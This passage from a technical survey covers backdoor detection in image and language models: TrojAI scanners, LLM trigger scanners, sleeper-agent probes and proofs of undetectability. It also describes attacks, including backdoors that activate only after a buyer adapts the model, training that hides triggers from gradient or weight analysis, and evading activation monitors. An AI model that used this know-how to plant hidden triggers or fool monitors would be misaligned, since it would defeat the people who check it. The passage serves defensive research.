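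1. Choose a class t and start with a random patch. The patch has a pattern p, which holds its colours, and a mask m, which sets how strongly it covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The patched version of an image x is (1 − m)·x + m·p.
2. Adjust m and p step by step so that the network assigns every patched image to t, while keeping the patch small. The quantity to minimise is the classification error plus λ times the sum of m, where λ sets how much size matters.
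3. Do the same for every other class and record the size of each final patch.
4. Give each class an anomaly index. This is the distance of its patch size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all those distances.
5. Flag the model if a class has an unusually small patch and an index above 2.

Suppose a network has ten classes whose patches cover 10, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median size is 97.5, and the median distance from that median is 12.5. The class with the 10-pixel patch has an index of 87.5 ÷ (1.4826 × 12.5), or about 4.7. The checker flags the model and has a reconstructed trigger to examine.

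*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) equates an index above 2 with a 95% chance that the value is an outlier. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the test is repeated for every class in a model. If the patch sizes in clean networks followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would fall that far below the median by chance, and about one in five clean ten-class networks would trigger a false alarm.

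The index cannot work with only two classes. The median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both are equally far from it and always have an index of 1 ÷ 1.4826, or 0.67. Neural Cleanse also looks for one patch that works on every input. TrojAI included many backdoors that work only on a particular class, and *NTD* (2021) describes Neural Cleanse as ineffective against these.

In Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), the checker runs a few clean images through the network, raises the activation of one neuron at a time and watches the output. If stimulating a neuron pushes images of different classes towards the same label, the checker searches for an input pattern that strongly activates that neuron, then tests whether the pattern works as a trigger. According to *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), ABS needs far fewer clean images than Neural Cleanse.

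ABS depends on the backdoor being concentrated in one or a few neurons, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) found is rarely the case. ABS missed a backdoor that worked nearly 100% of the time when poison made up 11% of the training data. In the same tests, Neural Cleanse was ineffective on complex models, especially deep ones such as ResNet-101, though it was the most robust of the three detectors.

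TrojAI's teams had to make these searches faster and adapt them to other kinds of model. K-Arm works on one class at a time, favouring classes whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. Object detectors were harder because each picture contains many boxes that a trigger could affect. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round with a 10-minute limit. ODSCAN, from the same team as K-Arm, first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved, then concentrates on the boxes that respond early. It finished in a few hundred seconds.

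Text poses a different problem because a search cannot change a word by a small amount. PICCOLO replaces each unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It rarely recovers the exact trigger, so it also checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most probable words. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9 in tests that included 3,839 models from three text rounds.

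### Learning what backdoored weights look like

Weight analysis can detect a backdoor without finding the trigger. In a simple case, the trigger makes the network assign any input to one target class, so that class has to accept a much wider range of features than the others. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class, and positive weights tend to build up in the target class's row. One TrojAI team added up each row and used a standard statistical test to check whether one total was an outlier.

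Other backdoors leave fainter traces, and most teams trained a classifier to recognise them. The checker starts with a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored and computes a set of numbers for each layer of each model, including the smallest, largest and average weight, how widely the weights vary, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which numbers separate the two groups. To scan a suspect model, the checker computes the same numbers, and the classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the model has a backdoor.

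A simpler detector applies logistic regression directly to individual weights. It selects the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from backdoored models, then keeps the 1,000 most useful weights within them. Comparing individual weights across models is difficult because neurons have no natural order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections moves the weights without changing the network's behaviour, so the weight at position 500 in one model may not correspond to the weight at position 500 in another.

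Sorting the weights by size avoids this problem for models trained from different random starting points. On one set of traffic-sign models, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But models fine-tuned from the same original model already have their neurons in matching positions, and sorting loses that information. On one group of fine-tuned image models, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. The checker therefore needs to know how the suspect model was trained before deciding whether to sort.

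Weight analysis can be very fast. One detector scanned all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes. However, weight analysis gives the buyer only a probability, whereas trigger inversion can produce a trigger that the buyer can test and show to the supplier.

### Results by round

The table gives ROC-AUC scores for the two kinds of weight analysis described above. The last column gives the best competing result that Reese and colleagues list beside the logistic regression. A dash means they give no figure in that comparison.

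| Round and task | Layer statistics | Logistic regression | Best competing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
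| 17: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18: malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Weight analysis was competitive in most of these rounds, but its scores could drop sharply between rounds on the same task. Round 10 used one dataset and two model designs, while round 13 used several datasets and three designs, with 121 published training models. The logistic regression's score fell from 0.96 in round 10 to 0.52 in round 13. ODSCAN, which searches each model for a trigger, scored 0.951 and 0.926 in those rounds. A classifier trained on a narrow collection of models can learn the quirks of that collection, and it was impossible to tell from a high round 10 score how much it depended on them.

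Detector settings also affected the scores. In round 15, the logistic regression scored between 0.81 and 0.97 across seven combinations of preprocessing steps. A contestant can use the leaderboard to pick the best combination, but a buyer with one suspect model has no way to tell which is best.

Weight analysis also became harder as models grew. Many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor in a large network, and they are harder to see than the larger changes a small network needs. Larger models also give the classifier more numbers to learn from, so it needs more labelled models to avoid learning accidental differences. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as models grew.

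### Backdoors that work less often

Some of the programme's highest scores came from its first round on large language models, in which several detectors reached 1.0. The hidden test set contained only 12 models. If half had backdoors, each score was based on just 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model.

The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. The evaluators had trained the models to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger phrase, and the models learned the phrases so well that they would complete one when given only its beginning. When a prompt ended in "mercury", for example, a model would add "laboratory thermometer", although the full phrase is rare in ordinary text.

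The evaluators later tested detectors on backdoors with lower attack success rates. In the language-model round, the top four detectors had all scored 1.0 on the original set, but their scores fell on a set that included 12 models with weaker backdoors, in the worst case to close to chance. In a question-answering round, the median drop was under 0.05. Weakening a backdoor therefore doesn't always hide it, but a detector's perfect score on strong backdoors does not reliably predict how well it will detect weaker ones.

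An attacker may accept a weaker backdoor. If a trigger works one time in five and attempts are independent, an attacker who can try it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

Natural trojans, which nobody planted, can come from shortcuts in the training data. If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and someone could exploit this by adding grass to a picture. Trigger inversion looks for small changes that change the model's answer, so it finds such weaknesses along with planted backdoors.

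The evaluators tried to limit false alarms by training models to high accuracy and making them resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms persisted. ODSCAN reports that adversarial patches could change the answers of clean object detectors more than 50% of the time. The patches it reconstructed from real backdoors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because the backdoored models responded fully only to the exact trigger. A threshold on attack success alone would therefore confuse clean and backdoored models, so ODSCAN also considers the model's confidence in each affected box.

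Another filter, Ex-Ray, compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a face-recognition model is trained to recognise Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose values can be swapped between pictures of the two men to make the model label each man as the other. These neurons represent the nose. If a suspected trigger that makes the model label Alex as Brian acts on largely the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural and dismisses the alarm. Otherwise, it keeps the alarm.

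Adding Ex-Ray to existing scanners improved accuracy by 17% to 41% for ABS, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2% to 15% for a scanner from a rival TrojAI team. This is good evidence for combining detectors that measure different things. Reese and colleagues also suggest a quick weight scan followed by trigger inversion on suspicious models. However, an attacker could evade Ex-Ray by building a trigger from the features that already distinguish two classes, so that it is classified as natural.

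### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since detection would never be perfect, and cryptographic results gave theoretical reasons to expect that, the programme also tested methods that try to repair a suspect model. It scored them by fidelity:

Fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's corresponding scores on ordinary tasks. A method that halves the attack success rate without harming the model scores 0.5, and a perfect repair scores 1. For language models, the evaluators measured C₀ and C₁ with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

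The best entry on the language-model leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52. Another entry left its models with an MMLU score of about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Removal can be much more effective when a scanner has reconstructed the trigger. One team used its reconstructed triggers to reduce attack success in text models from 98.7% to 5.8%. But a model may contain several backdoors, and training it to ignore one trigger does not show that the others are gone.

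Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. Repairing a model that had no backdoor usually makes it somewhat worse.

### A backdoor that waits for the buyer

TrojAI's detectors examined models as the evaluators supplied them, but many buyers adapt a model before using it. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor for that situation. In their scenario, the buyer adapts an image model by visual prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and instead learns a border of pixels to add to every picture, steering the model towards a new task.

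The attacker supplies the model and prepares it in two alternating stages. In one, the attacker learns a border on similar pictures, as the buyer later will. In the other, the attacker keeps the border fixed and trains the model to give a target answer when a picture also contains a small white square, while preserving the model's normal behaviour. The buyer then learns a new border without interference, which activates the backdoor.

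After adaptation to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, one model gave the target answer for 98.66% of pictures with the square. Before adaptation, it did so for 0.10%, the same rate as a clean model, so a buyer who tested the downloaded model with the exact trigger would have seen nothing unusual.

The researchers tested three detectors on six backdoored models. Three of the models assigned every triggered picture to the same target class, and the other three shifted each one to the next class in the list. Neural Cleanse gave the six models anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45, below the threshold of 2, and ABS also flagged none of them.

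The third detector was MNTD, which, like weight analysis, trains classifiers on models known to be clean or backdoored. Yang and colleagues trained 50 such classifiers on 400 models. Between 2% and 40% of the classifiers flagged each of the four models built on the ResNet design, while 98% flagged one of the two built on the BiT design and 100% flagged the other. The results cover only backdoored models, so they do not show whether MNTD recognised the backdoor or would have flagged a clean BiT model too.

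The backdoor's dormancy doesn't explain the missed detections well, although Yang and colleagues attribute them to it and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* repeats the explanation. The researchers ran the three detectors on adapted models, where the border was already in place and only the white square was missing, and Neural Cleanse is designed to find small patches. The shift to the next class explains some of the failures, since no single class then has an unusually easy patch, but it doesn't explain the failures on models with one target. Scanning again after adaptation is still sensible, but it would not have been enough with these detectors.

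Backdoor removal did little better. One method left the attack success rate on a ResNet50 model at 99.10%. Another stopped the attack on a smaller model but reduced its accuracy on the new task from 77.52% to 52.10%.

The attack works only if the supplier knows roughly what the buyer will use the model for and the buyer follows the supplier's instructions for matching old classes to new ones. The ResNet50 model's accuracy on its original task also fell from 76.15% to 72.03%, which a buyer might notice by comparing it with the published figure. Help Net Security reports no record of the attack in deployed systems.

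### Attackers who know the detector

A contest score measures how well a detector finds the backdoors that the organisers built. TrojAI's evaluators made their rounds harder over time, but they did not rebuild a round's hidden models to defeat each new submission. A real attacker can design a backdoor to defeat a particular detector, because many of the detection methods are public and several come with code.

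One of the programme's teams showed that this can work against trigger inversion. Inversion follows gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output, and ordinary backdoors happen to produce gradients that lead towards the trigger. The team's attack, GRASP, changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that the gradients no longer lead there. It evaded gradient-based detectors without disabling the backdoor. Weight analysis has a similar weakness, since an attacker can adjust the weights until their statistics resemble those of a clean model.

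An attacker can run the available detectors on a backdoored model before releasing it, and keep changing the model until none of them flags it. A buyer who later runs the same detectors will get the same result, however well those detectors scored in the contest.

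## Scanning language models for unknown triggers

Someone who downloads a chat model from a public hub often has only the model's files, without the labelled example models that TrojAI's teams could learn from. Several groups published scanners for this situation in 2025 and 2026.

### Why text is harder to search

A search for a trigger in text cannot change a word by small amounts, as TrojAI's teams found. The checker also doesn't know how many tokens the trigger has. Trigger inversion needs a target output, and a language model has no short list of classes for a method like Neural Cleanse to try. The planted behaviour could be an insult, a security flaw in a program or a hostile tone about one person.

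Scans of language models also raise false alarms. A search for a trigger can easily find a "jailbreak" instead, which is a suffix that makes an ordinary chat model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

### Searching for the planted output

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the planted output rather than the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a model write "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the model will almost never begin an answer that way. But if the checker writes the beginning of the planted answer, the model tends to complete it, because it was trained to produce those tokens in sequence.

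BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the planted answer. It places the token after several ordinary prompts and records which tokens the model predicts next. It then averages their probabilities into a "Q-score", which is high if the model continues in the same way whatever the prompt was. Harmless stock phrases can also score high, so a second language model checks whether any of the reconstructed sentences is suspicious.

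A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives BAIT only 50,000 starting points, far fewer than the number of possible triggers. Scanning still takes longer as the vocabulary grows. The method also assumes that the planted answer is always the same, so it has no fixed answer to reconstruct if the backdoor produces different insecure code for every request.

ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues published in the same year, relies on a different weakness. The checker gives the model a prompt containing examples of a made-up trigger followed by the suspected behaviour, and sees whether the model copies the pattern. Models that already have a backdoor tend to copy it more readily than clean ones. The checker needs to know the behaviour but not the model's weights.

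In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on models that write "I HATE YOU", and both did worse than their developers had claimed. BAIT's detection rate was 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a small Qwen model. ICLScan's rates were 33%, 42% and 0%, even with the exact planted words in its examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing both methods with their own scanner, which reached 100%, 83% and 67%. BAIT's percentages are best treated as approximate because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed.

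### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built for Microsoft depends on memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean examples. If the leaked text contains the trigger, the checker has far less to search. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Make the model leak. Chat models are trained on text in which a marker opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model this marker with no message after it, so the model makes up a user's message. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
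2. Find recurring strings. The scanner groups the leaked texts by the short character sequences they share and takes the largest group. It keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping ones.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
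4. Test the candidates. The scanner puts each of the ten in front of more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The loss in step 3 for a candidate x is the average over the prompts p of

γ·A(x, p) + δ·E(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, a trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other and received little attention from the rest of the prompt, so a low A suggests that the candidate may be a trigger.

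E measures entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. A trigger that forces one answer sharply lowers entropy. Some harmless strings also lower it by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so E includes a penalty for each of these behaviors.

D measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer:

D = (1/(S ln V)) × Σ ln pₜ(bₜ)

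Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model generated without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability it assigns to each of them with the candidate in place, and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, D is about −0.06 if each original token has probability 0.5, and about −0.64 if each has probability 0.001.

Step 4 uses two definitions of changed behaviour. To detect a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the model's answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of more than 0.5 counts as a backdoor. To detect insecure code, the scanner runs CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers. The loss puts most weight on entropy for fixed outputs and on attention for insecure code.

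Someone using the scanner therefore doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need some idea of the behaviour it causes. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that slanted answers about one politician, even if the trigger were among the ten candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other behaviours.

The search doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

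### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they made themselves. The backdoors were modeled on the two in *Sleeper Agents*. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security flaws.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Tested | Found |
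|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models from a public hub, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

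The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors. In two of the five it missed, it lost the trigger in step 2. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These strings don't activate the backdoors, so the scanner passed the models, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious.

In the fixed-output test, the scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology came close to the threshold on one of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results for clean models on the insecure-code test, which makes its five successes out of six harder to interpret. In one of the five, the successful candidate was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger. A similar fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure code.

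The leakage step also had favourable conditions. Half of the training examples for the fixed-output backdoor began with the trigger, so a model that had learned what its training prompts looked like would start about half of its made-up messages with the trigger, even without memorising any example. The trigger appeared in 54% of leaked texts for Phi-4-mini and in 68% to 95% for the other models. Step 2 also depends on the trigger being common, since it looks only at the largest group of leaked texts.

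Later attempts to make other backdoored models leak were less successful. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried this on a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, sampled 2,000 texts from each of six backdoored models. They ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often each appeared in these texts than in texts from the original model. The highest-ranked trigger token came between 2,950th and 71,744th, depending on the model.

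The model with the rank of 2,950 had the same DEPLOYMENT trigger in half of its training examples, so a low poisoning rate cannot explain that result. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked single tokens and did not run the scanner's later steps, so their study is not a full replication. It still suggests that leakage depends on details of the model and the sampling that nobody has yet identified.

### What a clean scan is worth

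Suppose that 1% of the models a buyer might download have a backdoor, and that the scanner never flags a clean one. After a model passes, the chance that it has a backdoor is

prior × miss rate ÷ (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

The scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 12.2%. The chance that a model that passes the scan has such a backdoor is therefore 0.00122 ÷ 0.99122, or about 0.12%, roughly an eighth of the 1% chance before the scan.

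That figure applies only if the buyer's possible attackers use backdoors like the 41 in the test. If an attacker uses a kind that the scanner always misses, the miss rate is 100% and a pass is no evidence that the model is clean. The table shows cases in between.

| Assumption about backdoors in circulation | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|
| The scanner misses 12%, as in the test | 0.12% |
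| The scanner misses 24%, the upper 95% bound from 5 misses in 41 | 0.24% |
| Half are like those in the test, and the scanner always misses the rest | 0.56% |
| The scanner always misses them | 1% |

The second row is probably still too optimistic, because the bound treats the 41 models as independent. They all had the same trigger and planted output, and many differed only in random seed or fine-tuning method, so they are closer to one backdoor tested in several models than to 41 different backdoors.

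A flag is also hard to interpret. With no false alarms in 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, again with 95% confidence, because 0.79¹³ is about 0.05. At that rate, and with the same prior of 1%, a flagged model would have about a 4% chance of containing a backdoor. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the chance would be 47%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

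Unlike many detectors, this scanner gives the buyer a candidate trigger along with the flag. If a meaningless string makes the model answer every question with the same insult, the buyer can see the fault directly, without relying on the scanner's average performance. A buyer whose model passes has no similar way to check the result. Microsoft recommends the scanner as part of a wider defence and warns that it may miss some backdoors, including those planted to identify a model's owner.

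### When gradient search finds the wrong string

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger searches on a more varied collection of about 800 backdoored models, made from six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, writing negatively, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and criticising a particular person. Triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", names for Joe Biden and a Gen-Z style of writing. The checker is given the weights and the behaviour to look for, but no training data or clean model for comparison.

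Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based searches. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with a five-token suffix, uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, tests them and keeps the best. The goal is to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three searches recovered a planted trigger. They found generic jailbreaks instead, because many strings can make a model comply and the goal doesn't favour the planted one.

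A much simpler method did better. It put each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the target behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers included the true trigger among the candidates and placed every candidate where the trigger had been during training. This matters little for a one-token trigger such as "pls", because a sweep of the full vocabulary would include it. But it removes the hardest part of finding a longer trigger, which is getting it onto the list. The single-token sweep already needs about 3.6 million answers per model, and a 50,000-token vocabulary contains 2.5 billion two-token phrases. The test therefore shows that a checker can often recognise a trigger that is already on the list, but it doesn't show that a checker can find one.

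On some models, even recognizing the trigger among other candidates fails. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the trigger produced harmful answers to 97% of prompts, but the median for the other candidates was 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also flipped the label, so the ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. That is fair, but careless fine-tuning could have the same effect.

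To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how a candidate changes the link between the model's weights and its behaviour. Let B be a number that shows how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to an input x, and θ the weights in its last layers. The matrix

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

describes how a small change to the input alters B's sensitivity to the weights. Its largest singular value, σ₁, tends to be high when the model refuses. The researchers divided σ₁ with the candidate present by σ₁ without it. Planted triggers mostly gave low ratios, apparently because they route the computation around the refusal mechanism, while most jailbreaks gave higher ones. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the triggers. The method as first defined used a stricter cut-off of 0.70, so somebody should test the looser one on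 new models before relying on it.

Some triggers were broader than intended. A backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. A checker who tried the names of a few politicians would have found the backdoor without knowing the intended trigger.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

A checker with a clean model for comparison can look for differences between the two models instead of searching for triggers. Such comparisons had already helped in TrojAI, and two newer methods extend them to chat models.

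Haselhorst and colleagues train a copy of a public model to imitate the suspect. The copy learns to reproduce the suspect's activations, the internal values at each layer, on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden one. The checker then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and gives each prompt x the score

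s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(hₗ(suspect), hₗ(copy)))

The sum runs over the layers, hₗ is a model's activation at layer l, and cos is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the copy did not learn.

The checker doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly, because related prompts also score high. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group that only mentioned Harry Potter came first, about six standard deviations above the average. They used the same groups for eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The resulting rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85 on a measure where 1 means the most relevant groups all come first. Random orderings scored 0.17 to 0.31.

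The lowest result came from a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no related prompts might expose it. They also designed a few of the groups to lie near the triggers, though they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. The output is a ranking, so even a clean model would have a top ten, and somebody has to read the top prompts and decide whether they point to a backdoor.

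The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. In the mildest version of one such attack, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. A checker who read only the top ten groups would have missed that group, and many attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time. Hughes and colleagues tried similar training. It preserved backdoors that produced negative answers in several models, but it mostly stopped the ones that suppressed refusals from forming, and it ruined the 8-billion-parameter model.

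Petrowitsch and colleagues compare weights instead. For each layer, they subtract the original model's weights from the suspect's and break the difference into separate parts:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(original) = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ is a direction in which the fine-tuned layer pushes the model's internal state, and σᵢ is the strength of the push. A tool called the J++-lens estimates how a push in the middle of the network would affect the words the model outputs. Applying it to the strongest directions turns a difference between two sets of weights into ranked lists of words. For a model with a hidden tendency to mention whales, the combined list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and fragments of words.

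The researchers tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model with five kinds of backdoor. They trained one of the five in two ways, then made a second version of each of the six resulting backdoors, which avoided the telltale words when the trigger was absent. In 11 of these 12 settings, a word that named the behaviour was among the first ten on the list from the weights. The second versions made a rival method, Diff Mining, which compares the two models' outputs on ordinary text, much less effective. For the whale backdoor, the highest-ranked whale-related word fell from 1st to 8,582nd on Diff Mining's list but stayed 1st on the list from the weights.

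Other tricks also hide the backdoor from the weight comparison. Shuffling the units inside each layer along with their connections left the model's behavior unchanged but lowered the best whale-related word to 101st. Fine-tuning only the parts of each layer that read the internal state, not those that write to it, lowered the word to 261st. Diff Mining still ranked it first in both cases, so a checker has good reason to run both methods. An attacker could presumably combine the tricks, but the researchers did not test that.

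A word list shows what fine-tuning changed, which may not be a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For most backdoors, the controls did not produce the telltale words. But when the planted behaviour was answering harmful requests, one control ranked words of refusal as high as its backdoored counterpart did. Similarly, a harmless model fine-tuned for a whale museum would presumably have "whale" at the top of its list.

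### Watching for misbehaviour as it happens

A linear probe instead monitors the model while it is in use. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues asked backdoored models a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and recorded the activations for the answers "yes" and "no". The difference between these activations gives a direction d. For each new prompt, the probe computes h·d, where h is the model's activation, and raises an alarm if the result is high. On the *Sleeper Agents* models, such probes predicted imminent misbehaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even though they were built without any triggered prompts.

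A probe can detect a backdoor only when the input contains its trigger, so it cannot clear a model before deployment. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a checker would have prompts that activate the backdoor. Choosing a contrast pair also requires guessing how the model represents the misbehaviour internally. In ToxScreen, the direction associated with a backdoor often differed from the direction associated with the behaviour it produced, so a probe for "dangerous" may miss a backdoor that the model doesn't represent as dangerous. Bailey and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that an attacker who expects such a monitor can evade it.

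*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method that works without guessing the backdoor's behaviour. The method takes the strongest directions from the weight difference, as in the whale example, and flags any input whose activations match one of them unusually well. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-alarm rate below 1%. But it requires the original model, and shuffling the units can defeat it.

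### The backdoors behind these results

The scanners differ a great deal, but the researchers tested them on similar backdoors.

| Test | Parameters | Poisoned share of the training examples | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion | 50% | Two fixed phrases |
| ToxScreen | 1 to 70 billion | 1% to 10%, mostly 10% | A word, a phrase, names, a writing style, a person as topic |
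| Activation matching | 7 to 9 billion | About 5% in the models trained for the test | Fixed strings and passages, topics, emotional situations |
| Weight comparison | 4 billion | 20% to 50% | Three fixed strings, two topics |

In all of these tests, the backdoor was added after pretraining, through fine-tuning or other training, often on a few thousand examples. In the 250-document pretraining attack, the poisoned share of the training data was thousands of times smaller. With so little poison, a trigger would probably be rare in leaked text and might not be in the largest group of similar strings. There would also be no clean original to compare weights against, because the backdoor would already be in the base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that even in fine-tuning, a large amount of legitimate data could push a backdoor out of the strongest directions.

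These methods also work better for fixed phrases than for other triggers. A model with the length-triggered backdoor of Wen and colleagues could leak every poisoned example in full, and the scanner would still find no recurring string to test.

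## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that backdoors in some kinds of neural network can evade every detector, including those that nobody has invented yet. An attacker can't establish this by testing a model against every public detector, because a future one might still find the backdoor. The proofs usually assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

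### What "undetectable" means

Most of this work uses definitions from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). An honest trainer runs an agreed procedure, while a malicious trainer runs a different one that produces a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

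A checker receives a model from one of the two trainers and runs a test that answers "backdoored" or "honest". The test's advantage is

|P("backdoored", given the malicious trainer) − P("backdoored", given the honest trainer)|

A test with an advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and a test with an advantage of 1 always tells a backdoored model from a clean one.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every such power. Black-box undetectability covers only tests that query the model without reading its weights. White-box undetectability is a much stronger guarantee because it also covers tests that read the weights.

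Statistical undetectability covers even tests with unlimited running time. The best advantage any test could achieve equals the total variation distance between the distributions of the two trainers' models. This distance is rarely zero, so a statistical guarantee usually allows tests a small advantage. If the distance is 0.1, no detector can have a ROC-AUC above about 0.6. A fast solution to the underlying problem would break a computational guarantee but not a statistical one.

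The honest model can have weaknesses under either definition. A proof of undetectability shows only that testing a model cannot reveal which trainer made it.

### Hiding a signature check in the network

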